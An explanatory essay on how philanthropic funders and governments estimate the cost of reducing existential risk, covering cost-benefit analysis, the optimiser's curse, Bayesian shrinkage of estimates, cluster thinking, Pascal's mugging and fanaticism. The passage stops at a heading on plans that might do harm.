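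Founders Pledge staff agreed that climate work isn't among the best ways to reduce existential risk, but defended the climate fund. Many of the organisation's 1,700 members want to give to climate causes and wouldn't move the money to AI safety or biosecurity. A funder's bar for grants depends on what else the same money could buy, so for a donor who will support only climate projects, the relevant comparison is with other climate projects.

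### What a government should pay

A government can raise its budget by taxing or borrowing, so it doesn't have to stop at a fixed sum. It should still buy the cheapest reductions in risk first, but it can continue until the next reduction costs more than it is worth. The value of the lives saved therefore matters in deciding when to stop.

Shulman and Thornley (2024), in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply this reasoning to the United States. They use the value of a statistical life, which agencies use to judge road safety and pollution rules. If people will each pay $700 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of death, 10,000 of them will pay $7 million in total to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for this value in 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

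A global catastrophe here means one that kills at least five billion people, though humanity might survive and recover. Combining Ord's estimates of 10% for AI and 3% for engineered pandemics with his 5% for full-scale nuclear war gives a risk of about 17% this century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

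They propose a ten-year programme that includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, safer laboratories, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. Their itemised costs come to about $320 billion, and they allow for $400 billion. They assume that the programme would cut the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, or 10 basis points. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the population, this saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation:

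**181,500 lives × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion**

The government pays at the start but most of the benefit may come later, so Shulman and Thornley discount the total benefit at 7% a year for ten years. This lowers it to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans already alive. Shulman and Thornley consider a cut in risk of 0.5 percentage points more likely. With that cut, the $11.8 million figure and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

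These calculations rest on careful estimates of the value of a life, but simply on an assumption about how much the programme reduces risk. Shulman and Thornley defend the assumed reduction of 0.1 percentage points by asking the reader to imagine many worlds that fit present evidence, and claiming that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. On their most cautious inputs, the programme breaks even if it reduces risk by about 0.06 points, or a thirtieth of the decade's risk. A reduction of 0.5 points, their preferred figure, would remove more than a quarter of that risk, which is a lot to expect from one country's spending.

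The pandemic part of the programme has firmer support because it doesn't depend on a forecast of an unprecedented disaster. COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, by one estimate. Cutting the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than the proposed pandemic measures cost.

Jones finds that the best level of spending is even higher for AI risk. In his baseline case, the risk of extinction is 1% over a decade, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. If future generations are given no weight, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP each year. Halving the assumed risk to 0.5% lowers the figure to 8.3%. Solving his equation for smaller risks shows that below about 0.24%, it is best to spend nothing, because even the first dollar would not reduce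 the risk enough to be worth spending.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to remove even a low risk of doom from AI. They conclude that underinvestment in safety is "colossal". But they compare a risky world with one where paying the money makes AI safe for certain, so their calculation estimates the value of safety without showing that this amount could buy it.

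### Why not pay still more?

If governments counted every possible future person, they could justify almost any sacrifice for a tiny reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley's examples include sealed underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation, paid for by cutting pensions and medical care. Voters would reject such a policy, and Shulman and Thornley also see moral objections to imposing it on them. Cost-benefit analysis, by contrast, rarely requires citizens to pay much more than is in their own interest, and American agencies already use it.

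They also argue that the ordinary approach would reduce existential risk by almost as much. The best projects for protecting the distant future, such as AI safety research and early detection of pathogens, also save present lives cheaply enough to qualify under that approach. Projects also make each other less effective. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen escapes and a 10% chance that an escape leads to an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safety measures that halve the chance of escape remove half a percentage point of risk. If a detection network has already halved the chance that an escape becomes a catastrophe, the same safety measures remove only a quarter of a point.

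This argument holds only if returns diminish faster than the logarithmic rule implies. Raising spending from $3 billion to $40 billion a year is 3.7 doublings, and raising it again to $400 billion is another 3.3. If each doubling removed the same share of the risk, the second increase would achieve nearly as much as the first, at ten times the cost. Shulman and Thornley's claim is plausible if the extra money would go to much worse projects, but they illustrate it with a graph, whose positions they call provisional, rather than with data.

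Refuges, which would help a small group survive and rebuild, are an exception. They would save few people alive today, so they look like poor value by the ordinary test. Shulman and Thornley would also count what citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future generations. If the average American would contribute $5 a year, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year on refuges and similar projects.

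### Spending now or saving

A private funder can also keep its money for later years. If its investments grow at a rate r and the price of a basis point grows at a rate g, then waiting t years changes the amount of risk it can buy by a factor of:

**((1 + r) ÷ (1 + g))ᵗ**

At a 5% return and constant prices, a funder who waits ten years can buy 63% more risk reduction. But money spent in ten years can't prevent a catastrophe that happens before then. If a third of the century's risk falls within the next decade and later grants can affect only the rest, the advantage shrinks to about 9%. If prices also rise by 2% a year because the cheapest opportunities run out, waiting buys about 11% less than spending now.

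These rates are guesses, and they differ between fields. A funder who expects advanced AI within a few years has a stronger reason to spend now on AI safety than on asteroid defence, where the danger changes little from decade to decade. Waiting can also bring better evidence about which plans work.

A foundation that intends to spend its whole endowment can also set its maximum price by estimating what its final grant, probably its least effective, will cost per basis point of risk removed. In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session from early 2021, Cotra described trying to estimate how much risk the "last long-termist dollar" would remove. Any plan that costs less per basis point than that final grant is worth funding at some point. If the plan will still be available later, the foundation can fund better ones first. Otherwise, as a reader of Grilo's analysis argued, the foundation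 should fund it now.

For example, a foundation might pay up to $50 million per basis point of risk reduction this year and expect to pay $200 million per basis point for its last grants. A plan that costs $100 million per basis point exceeds this year's limit. But if the plan is available only now, rejecting it saves money that will eventually buy half as much risk reduction. The reader gave preparation for nuclear war as an example of urgent work, since a war could come within a few years.

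Zhang's range of $100 million to $1 billion already partly allowed for timing. He was comfortable funding plans at about $100 million per basis point if the estimate was solid. At $300 million he leaned towards funding urgent plans, but wanted more research before funding those that could wait. At $1 billion he leaned against full funding, though he still supported research and seed money. A small grant might show that a plan is cheaper than it looks, and a price that is too high today could become acceptable if more donors arrive.

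## How do these estimates go wrong?

Funders compare plans by their estimated cost, so an error that makes a weak plan look cheap can lead them to fund it over a better one. An error that makes a good plan look expensive can do as much damage but draws less attention, because the plan is never carried out. Some errors occur because funders measure the wrong thing. They may confuse period risk with cumulative risk, confuse what safety is worth with what it costs, or leave out the chance that a plan does harm. Other errors occur even when everyone agrees on what to measure.

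### Letting the stakes stand in for the plan

In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky describes an argument he had heard from many people. They said that charities that try to prevent human extinction must be the best to support, because saving humanity is worth so much that "any imaginable probability of success" is enough.

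Suppose a $1 million plan would remove one basis point of risk if it worked, and that 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake. With a one in a billion chance of success, the plan saves 1,000 lives in expectation, at $1,000 each, a fifth of what a good health charity spends to save a life. One in a billion sounds cautious, but if the chance is really one in a trillion, the same money saves one life in expectation. Nobody can tell these two probabilities apart by reading a proposal, so the plan can look worth funding because of the assumed number of future lives, without anyone having judged whether it would work.

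A funder can check whether the size of the stakes has distorted an estimate of a plan's chance of success by imagining that the stakes were a thousandth as large. If a new detector is meant to catch a pathogen that could kill eight billion people, the funder can ask how likely it would be to catch one that could kill eight million. The detector works equally well in both cases, so the estimate should stay about the same. Larger stakes can sometimes raise the chance of success, for example by attracting better staff or political support, but the funder should then be able to say who would act differently and why. Estimating the chance of success before anyone discusses the stakes also helps.

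Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, made a similar point in a comment under Karnofsky's essay. He thought biological warfare was an enormous potential problem, but in 2011 he saw little that private donors could do about it. He believed a more detailed cost-effectiveness calculation would not have helped until people understood the danger well enough to act.

### The optimiser's curse

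Even if a funder's estimates are right on average, the plan it picks will probably turn out worse than estimated, because a plan is more likely to be picked if its value was overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of one unit (so about two-thirds of the estimates fall within one unit of the truth). On average, the highest of the three estimates is 0.85 units too high.

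The disappointment is smaller when the options really differ, because the best one often wins on merit. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) reported that the disappointment shrinks more slowly with these differences than they had first calculated. If the options are one unit apart, the best one ranks first 73% of the time, but the winner falls short of its estimate by an average of 0.54 units, rather than the 0.22 given in the original paper.

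The problem is worse when some estimates are rougher than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a choice between 30 charities whose true results varied with a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per $1 million. The errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50 lives for half of the charities and 200 for the other half. The two halves were equally good on average, but a funder that backed the highest estimate chose from the rougher half 93% of the time. It would have saved nearly twice as many lives by ignoring that half. A funder who compares an asteroid survey with a campaign for AI regulation has a similar problem, because astronomers can count the asteroids they find, while any estimate of the campaign's effect is mostly guesswork.

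### Shrinking an estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is what the funder would expect of such a plan before seeing the estimate. The corrected value is a weighted average of the two. If both the true values and the errors follow a bell curve, the weight on the estimate is:

**weight = (spread of true values)² ÷ ((spread of true values)² + (spread of errors)²)**

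Plans to reduce existential risk can differ by factors of ten or a thousand, so a base-10 logarithmic scale is easier to use. On this scale, a typical plan scores 0, a plan ten times as good scores 1, and a plan a thousand times as good scores 3. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of plans fall between a tenth as good and ten times as good as the typical one. The funder's estimate for a new plan is 3, with an error of 1.5.

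**weight = 1² ÷ (1² + 1.5²) ≈ 0.308**

**corrected estimate = 0.308 × 3 + 0.692 × 0 ≈ 0.92**

A plan that looked 1,000 times better than a typical one is probably only about 8 times better, since 10 to the power of 0.92 is about 8. If a typical plan costs $1 billion per basis point, this one seemed to cost $1 million but probably costs about $120 million.

The table shows how the correction changes with the quality of the estimate and the spread of the prior. Every case starts with an estimate that the plan is 1,000 times as good as a typical one.

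| Standard deviation of the prior | Error of 0.5 | Error of 1.5 | Error of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 times | 2 times | 1.2 times |
| 1 | 251 times | 8 times | 2 times |
| 2 | 666 times | 83 times | 8 times |

These figures are medians, so the plan is as likely to be better than its figure as worse. The average value of the plan in the worked example is about 52 times that of the median plan, because there is a small chance that it is hundreds of times better. A funder who wants to remove as much risk as possible should use averages for both this plan and the alternatives. Under this prior, a plan chosen at random is on average 14 times as good as the median plan, so the promising plan's average value is less than four times that of a random choice.

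In titotal's simulation, the correction multiplied the better-grounded estimates by 0.8 and the rougher ones by 0.2. The funder then chose the right half of the charities 75% of the time, up from about 30%. But titotal knew the true spreads from having invented them, and real funders have to guess. They can also overcorrect. In *On Priors*, Dickens (2016) realised he had widened his error ranges to allow for overoptimism and then applied a prior that already allowed for it. GiveWell multiplies the main result for deworming by 0.13 because that result relies on one study with surprisingly large effects. Applying a full correction for the optimiser's curse as well would discount the same lucky result twice.

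### Sequence and cluster thinking

Karnofsky used this kind of correction to argue that funders should not rank charities by rough estimates alone, because such a ranking doesn't account for the strength of the evidence. The same method would rank a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars above one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Some people arbitrarily lower estimates that look too high, but he thinks they usually lower them far too little.

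Some claims are so rough that their error is as large as the claim itself. Let X be the size of such a claim, measured in standard deviations of the funder's prior on an ordinary scale, not a logarithmic one. A funder who assumes the claim is 99.99% likely to be worthless still values it at X/10,000, which grows without limit as the claim grows. Weighing the claim against the prior instead gives X ÷ (X² + 1), which is 0.5 for a claim of 1, about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and about 0.01 for a claim of 100. If the reasoning stays equally rough, a bigger claim deserves less weight. Several independent estimates that agree can support a bigger claim. In the model from GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, four such estimates raise the maximum corrected value of a claim from 0.5 to 1.

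Karnofsky doubted that anyone could write down a suitable prior for charity, so he preferred to combine calculations with intuition and other kinds of evidence. Toby Ord agreed that estimates need adjusting, but replied that this was a reason to calculate expected value properly, not to stop maximising it. Amodei thought the proper calculation was often too hard in practice, and compared it to explaining the Second World War by simulating every particle on Earth. Another commenter, Jonah S., objected that intuition is poor at telling a good option from one a thousand times better.

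GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014) develops Karnofsky's view by contrasting two ways of deciding. Sequence thinking means putting a best guess for every factor into one model and accepting the answer. Cluster thinking means looking at the decision from several perspectives and limiting how much any uncertain perspective can count.

His example compares Charity A, which vaccinates children, with Charity B, which does research that might help people to settle space. A sequence thinker might halve the estimate for A twice, leaving a quarter of it, and cut the estimate for B by 95%, then 75%, 80% and 95%, leaving one part in 8,000. B still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times higher than A's, which can easily happen when that estimate includes everyone who might ever live in space. A cluster thinker treats the calculation as one weak point in favour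 of B. A has the better organisation, more support from experts and a stronger record for charities of its type, so A wins. To a cluster thinker, a shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times better than another counts for no more than a shaky argument that it is ten times better.

The main advantage of cluster thinking is that one bad number can't ruin the decision. Karnofsky cites the economist Robin Hanson's case for cryonics (preserving bodies at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them), which depends on ten propositions that Hanson considered each 50% to 80% likely. If one of them really had a probability of 1 in 100,000, the final estimate would be at least 50,000 times too high.

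A funder who uses cluster thinking may never act on a large estimate, even when it is right. Karnofsky accepts that sequence thinking is better for discussion and for discovering surprising opportunities. Existential risk poses a particular difficulty because conventional wisdom and past track records are poor guides to disasters that have never happened. Relying on intuition does not avoid the optimiser's curse either, because someone who compares options informally is still choosing the best-looking one from a set of uncertain impressions (Coverage Critic, 2019).

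### Which prior?

The correction depends heavily on the prior. In the table above, doubling the prior's standard deviation from 1 to 2 raises the corrected value from 8 times a typical plan to 83. David Barry, a reader of Karnofsky's essay, supposed that a published figure of $100 per life saved, for treating a parasitic disease, came from the top 5% of charities doing that work. The typical charity would then spend about $4,500 to save a life if the middle 95% of those charities cover a ten-thousandfold range of cost-effectiveness, but only $260 if they cover a tenfold range.

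Carl Shulman, who later co-wrote the case for more government spending on catastrophic risks, thought that Karnofsky's bell-curve prior ruled out things that had already happened. If a funder assumes that the value of charities follows a bell curve in ordinary units, hardly any evidence could convince them that one charity is 100 times as good as another that already beats 90% of the rest. But smallpox vaccination did far more good than most charity. Astronomers had also tracked 90% of the asteroids as big as the one that killed the dinosaurs, for a few million dollars a year over a couple of decades. If humanity has a vast future, that was extremely good value. A funder whose prior rules out value that high would have to conclude that humanity has no vast future. Shulman calls this the "Charity Doomsday Argument" and thinks it absurd to predict the end of civilisation from opinions about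 charity.

Karnofsky replied that he had used a bell curve in ordinary units for simplicity, and that a log-normal distribution (a bell curve in logarithms) was easier to defend. Ord thought that even this made extremely good charities too rare. For a funder who only compares ways to reduce existential risk, much of the problem goes away if the prior describes basis points of existential risk removed per dollar. The size of the future doesn't affect that number, so a sceptical prior about it implies nothing about how long humanity will last. The problem remains for a funder who compares asteroid tracking with malaria nets.

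Dickens shows how much the shape of the prior can matter in such a comparison. He tried log-normal priors and Pareto priors, whose heavier tails make extremely good plans much less rare. The results below are multiples of the value of giving cash to poor households.

| Plan | Raw estimate | With a log-normal prior | With a Pareto prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | 11 | 5.8 | 6.8 |
| AI safety | 10⁴⁰ | 225 | 9 × 10¹⁶ |

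(The Pareto figures are averages and the log-normal figures are medians, which exaggerates the gap, but the Pareto median for AI safety would still be about two trillion.)

The log-normal prior shrinks the number of zeros in a claim by a fixed proportion, and here it keeps only 6% of the 40. The Pareto prior removes a fixed number of zeros from any very large claim, about 23 here. A heavy tail therefore greatly changes the result for very large claims but may not help smaller ones. Even with the heaviest-tailed prior that Dickens tried, the earlier plan that looked 1,000 times better would have a corrected median of only about 3.5 times the typical plan, compared with 8 times in the worked example.

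Dickens chose the log-normal prior partly because he couldn't believe that $1 for AI safety was worth $94 quadrillion in cash transfers. His disbelief is understandable, but a prior chosen to avoid a conclusion can't provide independent evidence against it. Shulman suggested giving some weight to several shapes of prior and updating the weights as evidence comes in, but the heavy-tailed prior would still have a lot of influence. If Dickens simply averaged his two results for AI safety, with 90% of the weight on the log-normal one, $1 would still be worth more than $9 quadrillion in cash transfers. The correction is much more useful for comparing plans within a field, where estimates differ by fewer orders of magnitude.

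### Copies of the same guess

When several published prices agree, they may all come from one person's estimate. According to Sempere, Thomas Kwa wrote an unpublished document that priced a wide range of effective altruist projects by working backwards from Linchuan Zhang's gut-feeling range of $100 million to $1 billion per basis point. Someone who saw both sets of prices might think Kwa had confirmed Zhang's range.

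Another answer to Zhang's question openly started from its conclusion, a method the writer twice said was wrong. The writer took an opinion from Ben Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, that the Long-Term Future Fund was perhaps 10 to 100 times as cost-effective as a global health fund. If a health charity saves a life for $4,250 and a basis point of risk represents 800,000 lives, removing one basis point would cost between $34 million and $340 million. This overlaps with Zhang's range, but the calculation includes no evidence about how much risk any grant removes.

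Agreement between estimates is strong evidence only if they were made independently. In the worked example, one estimate of "1,000 times better" shrank to 8 times. If four people had reached that figure independently, with equally large errors, their average would have half the error and would shrink only to about 83 times. If three of them had copied the first, the estimate should still shrink to 8 times. Before averaging published figures, a funder should find out where each one came from.

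### Several funders, one result

If several funders pay for a project, each may claim all of its benefits. GiveWell imagines a charity that asks 50 million people for $1 each, on condition that all the others give too. The charity could tell every donor that their dollar had secured the whole $50 million. If funders accept such claims, a foundation that would have paid for a project anyway also has a reason to make its gift conditional on matching donations, because the condition can draw in other people's money.

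Estimates can go wrong when several funders each take full credit for the same result. Suppose three foundations each give $10 million to a project that reduces existential risk by one basis point and needs all three contributions. Each foundation calculates a cost of $10 million per basis point and rejects other plans at $15 million. But the project cost $30 million in total, which could have removed two basis points if spent on those other plans. One foundation's calculation would be correct if the other two had already committed their money and had no other good use for it. Otherwise, the foundation should include their contributions in the cost or share the credit with them. Shapley values provide an exact rule for sharing credit, but it is impractical.

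### Multiplying guesses that depend on each other

The invented safety test described earlier had a 30% chance of working, a 20% chance that regulators would adopt it, a 50% chance that they wouldn't have adopted an equally good test anyway, and an effect of 10 basis points if everything went well. Multiplying these numbers gave a price of about $33 million per basis point, which is right only if a test's effect is unrelated to its chance of adoption.

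Suppose a working test is equally likely to be strict or lenient. A strict test would remove 20 basis points, but companies would fight it and regulators would have only a 5% chance of adopting it. A lenient test would remove nothing and have a 35% chance of adoption. The averages are still 20% and 10 basis points, which multiply to 2 basis points. The correct figure is much lower:

**0.5 × 5% × 20 + 0.5 × 35% × 0 = 0.5 basis points**

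The price rises to about $133 million per basis point. A funder can avoid this error by calculating the result separately for each type of test and then averaging the results.

Using a single number for an uncertain input can also distort the result, sometimes in the opposite direction. If the 10 basis points was the middle of a range from 1 to 100, with every doubling equally likely, the average would be 21.5 basis points. With the original probabilities, the price would fall to about $15.5 million. About half of that average comes from outcomes where the test removes 50 basis points or more, so the funder should examine the top of the range most carefully.

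### Estimates from people with a stake in the answer

Applicants' estimates can be too optimistic because applicants want the grant and usually believe in their project. But they also know the project better than anyone, so a funder can't ignore their figures. Karnofsky adds that if donors give to whichever charity has the highest estimated value, charities have an incentive to announce a promising programme and keep quiet about how well they run it. In his experience, the more closely GiveWell examined a cost-effectiveness estimate, the more unjustified optimism it found.

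Shrinking an estimate for the optimiser's curse doesn't correct for habitual exaggeration, because the standard formula assumes that errors are as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic. If the applicant in the worked example habitually exaggerates tenfold, the funder should first reduce the estimate from 3 to 2 powers of ten and then shrink it. The plan is then estimated to be about 4 times as good as a typical one, instead of 8 times.

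Funders rarely know how much an estimate is exaggerated, so having someone with no stake repeat the calculation is more practical than adjusting the estimate. When Rethink Priorities and ALLFED reached estimates for emergency food that differed a hundredfold, most of the gap could be traced to one input because both had written out their steps. Outsiders can have a stake too, such as a reputation for scepticism or a rival project to fund, so funders should ask reviewers to justify low numbers as carefully as high ones.

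### Errors that make good plans look bad

Plans at the bottom of a ranking have often been underestimated, which is the reverse of the optimiser's curse. With the same prior and error as before, a plan that looks 100 times worse than a typical one is probably only about 4 times worse. A funder that rejects most applications after a quick look will therefore reject some good ones. It can estimate how often this happens by fully reviewing a random sample of the rejected plans.

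Splitting a plan into too many steps can also make it look hopeless. Suppose a plan has a 50% chance of success, and an analyst breaks it into ten steps. Giving each step 80% may seem generous, but the product is only 11%. The steps would need to average about 93% for the product to be 50%, and many people hesitate to be that confident about anything in a grant proposal. Hanson's estimate from ten propositions could have been too low as easily as too high.

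An analyst who multiplies the chances of each step will underestimate a plan's chance of success if success at one step makes the next more likely. Suppose a plan has three steps, and its team is equally likely to be very good, with a 90% chance of success at each step, or poor, with a 10% chance. Each step on its own has a 50% chance, so multiplying gives a 12.5% chance that all three succeed. The real figure is 36.5%, because a team that completes the first step is probably a good one. A funder can guard against this error by estimating the chance of the whole plan before dividing it into steps, comparing the two estimates, and merging steps that depend on the same thing.

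A chain of steps also describes only one way to succeed. In the original safety test example, the plan fails if regulators don't adopt the test. But suppose that in those cases there is a 25% chance that leading AI companies use it voluntarily, with half the effect, and the same 50% chance that they wouldn't have used an equally good test anyway. The second route adds:

**0.3 × 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5 × 5 basis points = 0.15 basis points**

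The expected reduction in risk rises from 0.3 to 0.45 basis points, so the cost per basis point falls from $33 million to about $22 million. A third route, such as insurers requiring the test, would lower that cost further.

Karnofsky argues that factors left out of an estimate usually make a plan look better than it is. This is likely when an enthusiast made the estimate and overlooked obstacles. A sceptical reviewer may instead overlook ways the plan could succeed. The funder can ask the enthusiast to list ways the plan could fail and the sceptic to list ways it could work, then have both estimate the chances again.

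## Should a funder back a long shot, or a plan that might backfire?

At $27 million per basis point, the median in Sempere's estimate for AI safety, a $1 million grant has about a 1 in 270,000 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe. It also has some chance of causing one. A funder who maximises expected value can accept both the long odds and the risk of harm as long as the average effect is good. Critics think this approach fails when the probabilities are tiny, and some donors don't want to gamble with everyone's survival even at good odds.

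### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun and tries to talk the mathematician Blaise Pascal out of his wallet. The mugger claims to have magical powers and offers Pascal extra days of happy life in return. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger can and will keep such a promise, however generous. He values the wallet as much as one happy day. The mugger therefore promises 1,000 quadrillion days, which is worth 100 days in expectation, and Pascal hands over the wallet. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had named the problem in a 2007 blog post.

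Pascal's mistake may be to keep the probability fixed while the promise grows. He is more careful earlier, when the mugger offers money. He puts the chance of getting back 100 livres at 1 in 1,000 and the chance of getting 20,000 much lower, because he doubts the man has that much. If the probability falls at least as fast as the promise grows, a bigger promise is worth no more than a smaller one. The bell-curve correction in the previous section has this effect, but with a heavy-tailed prior, a large enough promise still outweighs its low probability.

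*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) describes a less outlandish version. A donor can spend $2,000 on malaria nets that are certain to save one life, or on research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be everywhere in the far future of the universe. If the research succeeds and the universe has the right structure, infinitely many happy lives could run on such computers. A donor who maximises expected value and counts every extra happy life equally should fund the research even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

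Wilkinson calls the general principle fanaticism. It holds that a gamble with any chance of winning, however small, is better than a given sure gain if the prize, though finite, is large enough.

### Why fanaticism is hard to avoid

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. Each further swap offers ten times as many years, with a probability about 0.1% lower than the last. After 50,000 swaps, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of surviving the night.

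One response is to accept every swap, which is fanaticism (Beckstead and Thomas call it recklessness). Another is to refuse one of the swaps because no prize, however large, could make up for a tiny drop in the chance of winning it, which they call timidity. The remaining option is to say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. This gives up transitivity, the rule that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

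Timidity has strange results, even though it may sound sensible. A timid person might think that a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives is at least as good as a 9.9% chance of saving any number of lives. Suppose a lottery has a 10% chance of triggering a rescue of 1,000 people. An engineer changes the rescue so that, if triggered, it has a 99% chance of saving 10,000 people and a 1% chance of saving 999. This is clearly an improvement. A second change raises the larger number to 100,000 and lowers the smaller one to 998, which is better again. After a thousand such changes, the lottery has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves nobody. The timid person has to say that this is no better than the original lottery, even though every change was an improvement.

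In *Expected Value Fanaticism*, Kosonen gives another argument for fanaticism, which doesn't assume that anyone should maximise expected value. In a small version with invented numbers, a funder can create one happy life for certain or take a 28% chance of creating four. There may also be happy lives on a distant planet, which the funder can't affect. The gamble happens to succeed exactly when that planet is empty.

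| Probability | Lives on the distant planet | Total if the funder takes the sure life | Total if the funder gambles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 24% | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 24% | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 24% | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Both options give a 24% chance of two lives in total and a 24% chance of three. The gamble gives a 28% chance of four lives and a 24% chance of one, while the sure option gives a 24% chance of four and a 28% chance of one. The gamble is therefore better when the distant planet is included. If lives that the funder can't affect are irrelevant to the choice, the gamble must also be better when the planet is left out. With a million rows instead of four, the same reasoning shows that a chance of just over one in a million of creating a million lives is better than creating one for certain. Adding more rows can make the chance as small as one likes.

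The argument's two principles contradict each other when a gamble can have infinitely many outcomes. Kosonen's example is a game that produces 2, 4, 8 or more happy lives, depending on how many coin tosses it takes to get heads. A worse version always produces one life fewer. Yet a pair of the better games and a pair of the worse ones can be arranged so that both pairs give the same odds of every total. At least one principle must therefore fail in its general form. Wilkinson defends a related argument against similar attacks in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

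Wilkinson also replies to people who find fanaticism too absurd to consider, arguing that intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. In another, participants would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. This is a good reason to distrust the feeling that a tiny chance can't matter, but it doesn't show that a tiny chance of a large enough prize is always the better option.

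### Ignoring very small probabilities

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), the philosopher Bradley Monton proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. He argues that people live only once and don't have time for a series of extreme gambles to average out. Wilkinson thinks this reasoning makes sense for choices about one's own life, but less for moral choices, since what happens to the world depends on decisions by a great many people.

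The proposal also needs a rule for what counts as one outcome. A 50% chance of ten more happy years covers countless ways those years could go, each with a tiny probability, and ignoring all of them would make the offer worthless. Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better rule, which ignores only the very best and very worst results of a gamble, up to some small total probability at each end. But Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that any precise rule of this kind either allows fanatical choices or leads people to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

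A funder would also have to choose the threshold. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, which is a basis point. At $27 million per basis point, a single $27 million grant would just meet this threshold, while 27 grants of $1 million would each fall below it and count for nothing, even if together they paid for the same work.

### Is a grant like the mugger's offer?

The blog post *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* makes the same objection. It roughly estimates that crossing a British road once without looking adds an 8 in a million risk of injury. Someone who ignored risks of that size would never look. But doing this once a day for 80 years would carry about a 20% chance of injury, so a sensible person judges the habit as a whole.

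The 1 in 270,000 chance that a $1 million grant prevents a catastrophe is about half the risk from carelessly crossing a road once, and tens of billions of times the chance Pascal gave the mugger. Sempere's most optimistic estimate is that AI safety work so far has cut existential risk by two percentage points, which is not negligible, and each grant pays for a small part of that work. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares working on such risks to voting, where one person's vote rarely decides the result but many votes together do.

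This defence works if the chances of many grants add up to something substantial. A thousand detectors for new pathogens in different cities can protect far more people than one. But if the structure of the universe rules out positronium computers, a thousand grants to research them will all fail. A funder can therefore ask whether a thousand similar grants would together have a reasonable chance of success. Existential-risk grants can fail this test too. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger asks a man in a pub to buy him a pint, citing the minute chance that an everyday action affects humanity's long-term future. Bostrom's own example of a hundredth of a microdoom multiplied by 10¹⁶ future lives is closer to the mugger's argument than to a typical grant.

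Fanaticism matters less when a funder is choosing between two plans to prevent extinction, because the benefit of success is the same for both. It matters more when the funder compares either plan with malaria nets, or with a plan whose backers promise a vastly bigger future.

### Backing many long shots

Funders can make long shots easier to accept by backing many of them. In a 2016 essay, Karnofsky called Open Philanthropy's version of this "hits-based giving". He wrote that the foundation was willing to make grants with more than a 90% chance of failure if their expected value was high enough, much as venture capital firms expect a few big successes to pay for many losses. His examples included the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the crop research behind the Green Revolution and Katharine McCormick's funding of the contraceptive pill.

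Suppose a funder makes 20 grants of $5 million. Each has a 10% chance of cutting existential risk by five basis points and otherwise does nothing. Most will fail, but there is an 88% chance that at least one succeeds. The expected reduction is ten basis points for $100 million, or $10 million per basis point. Even a success has only a 1 in 2,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. Backing many projects makes it likely that some will achieve their immediate aims, which a funder can observe, but the money is still unlikely to prevent a catastrophe. A funder with poor judgment would also see mostly failures, so a long run of them is hard to interpret.

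Open Philanthropy's other answer was worldview diversification, which means dividing the budget between different views about whose interests count and what kind of evidence to trust. Suppose a foundation thinks there is an 80% chance that only people alive now matter and a 20% chance that all of Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives do. If it averages the two views, cutting existential risk by one basis point is worth about 200 billion lives, nearly all of them in the future, so almost all the money goes to the grants that are best under the less likely view. A foundation that diversifies might instead give each view a budget and choose the best grants by that view's standards.

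Splitting the budget between views limits the damage if one of them is badly wrong, and it makes more sense when returns diminish quickly within each area. But the foundation then knowingly turns down grants that its combined estimate ranks higher. There is also no obvious formula for setting the shares. Giving a fifth of the budget to a view with a 20% chance of being right ignores how much more is at stake under one view than another, even though it looks fair.

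### When a plan might do harm

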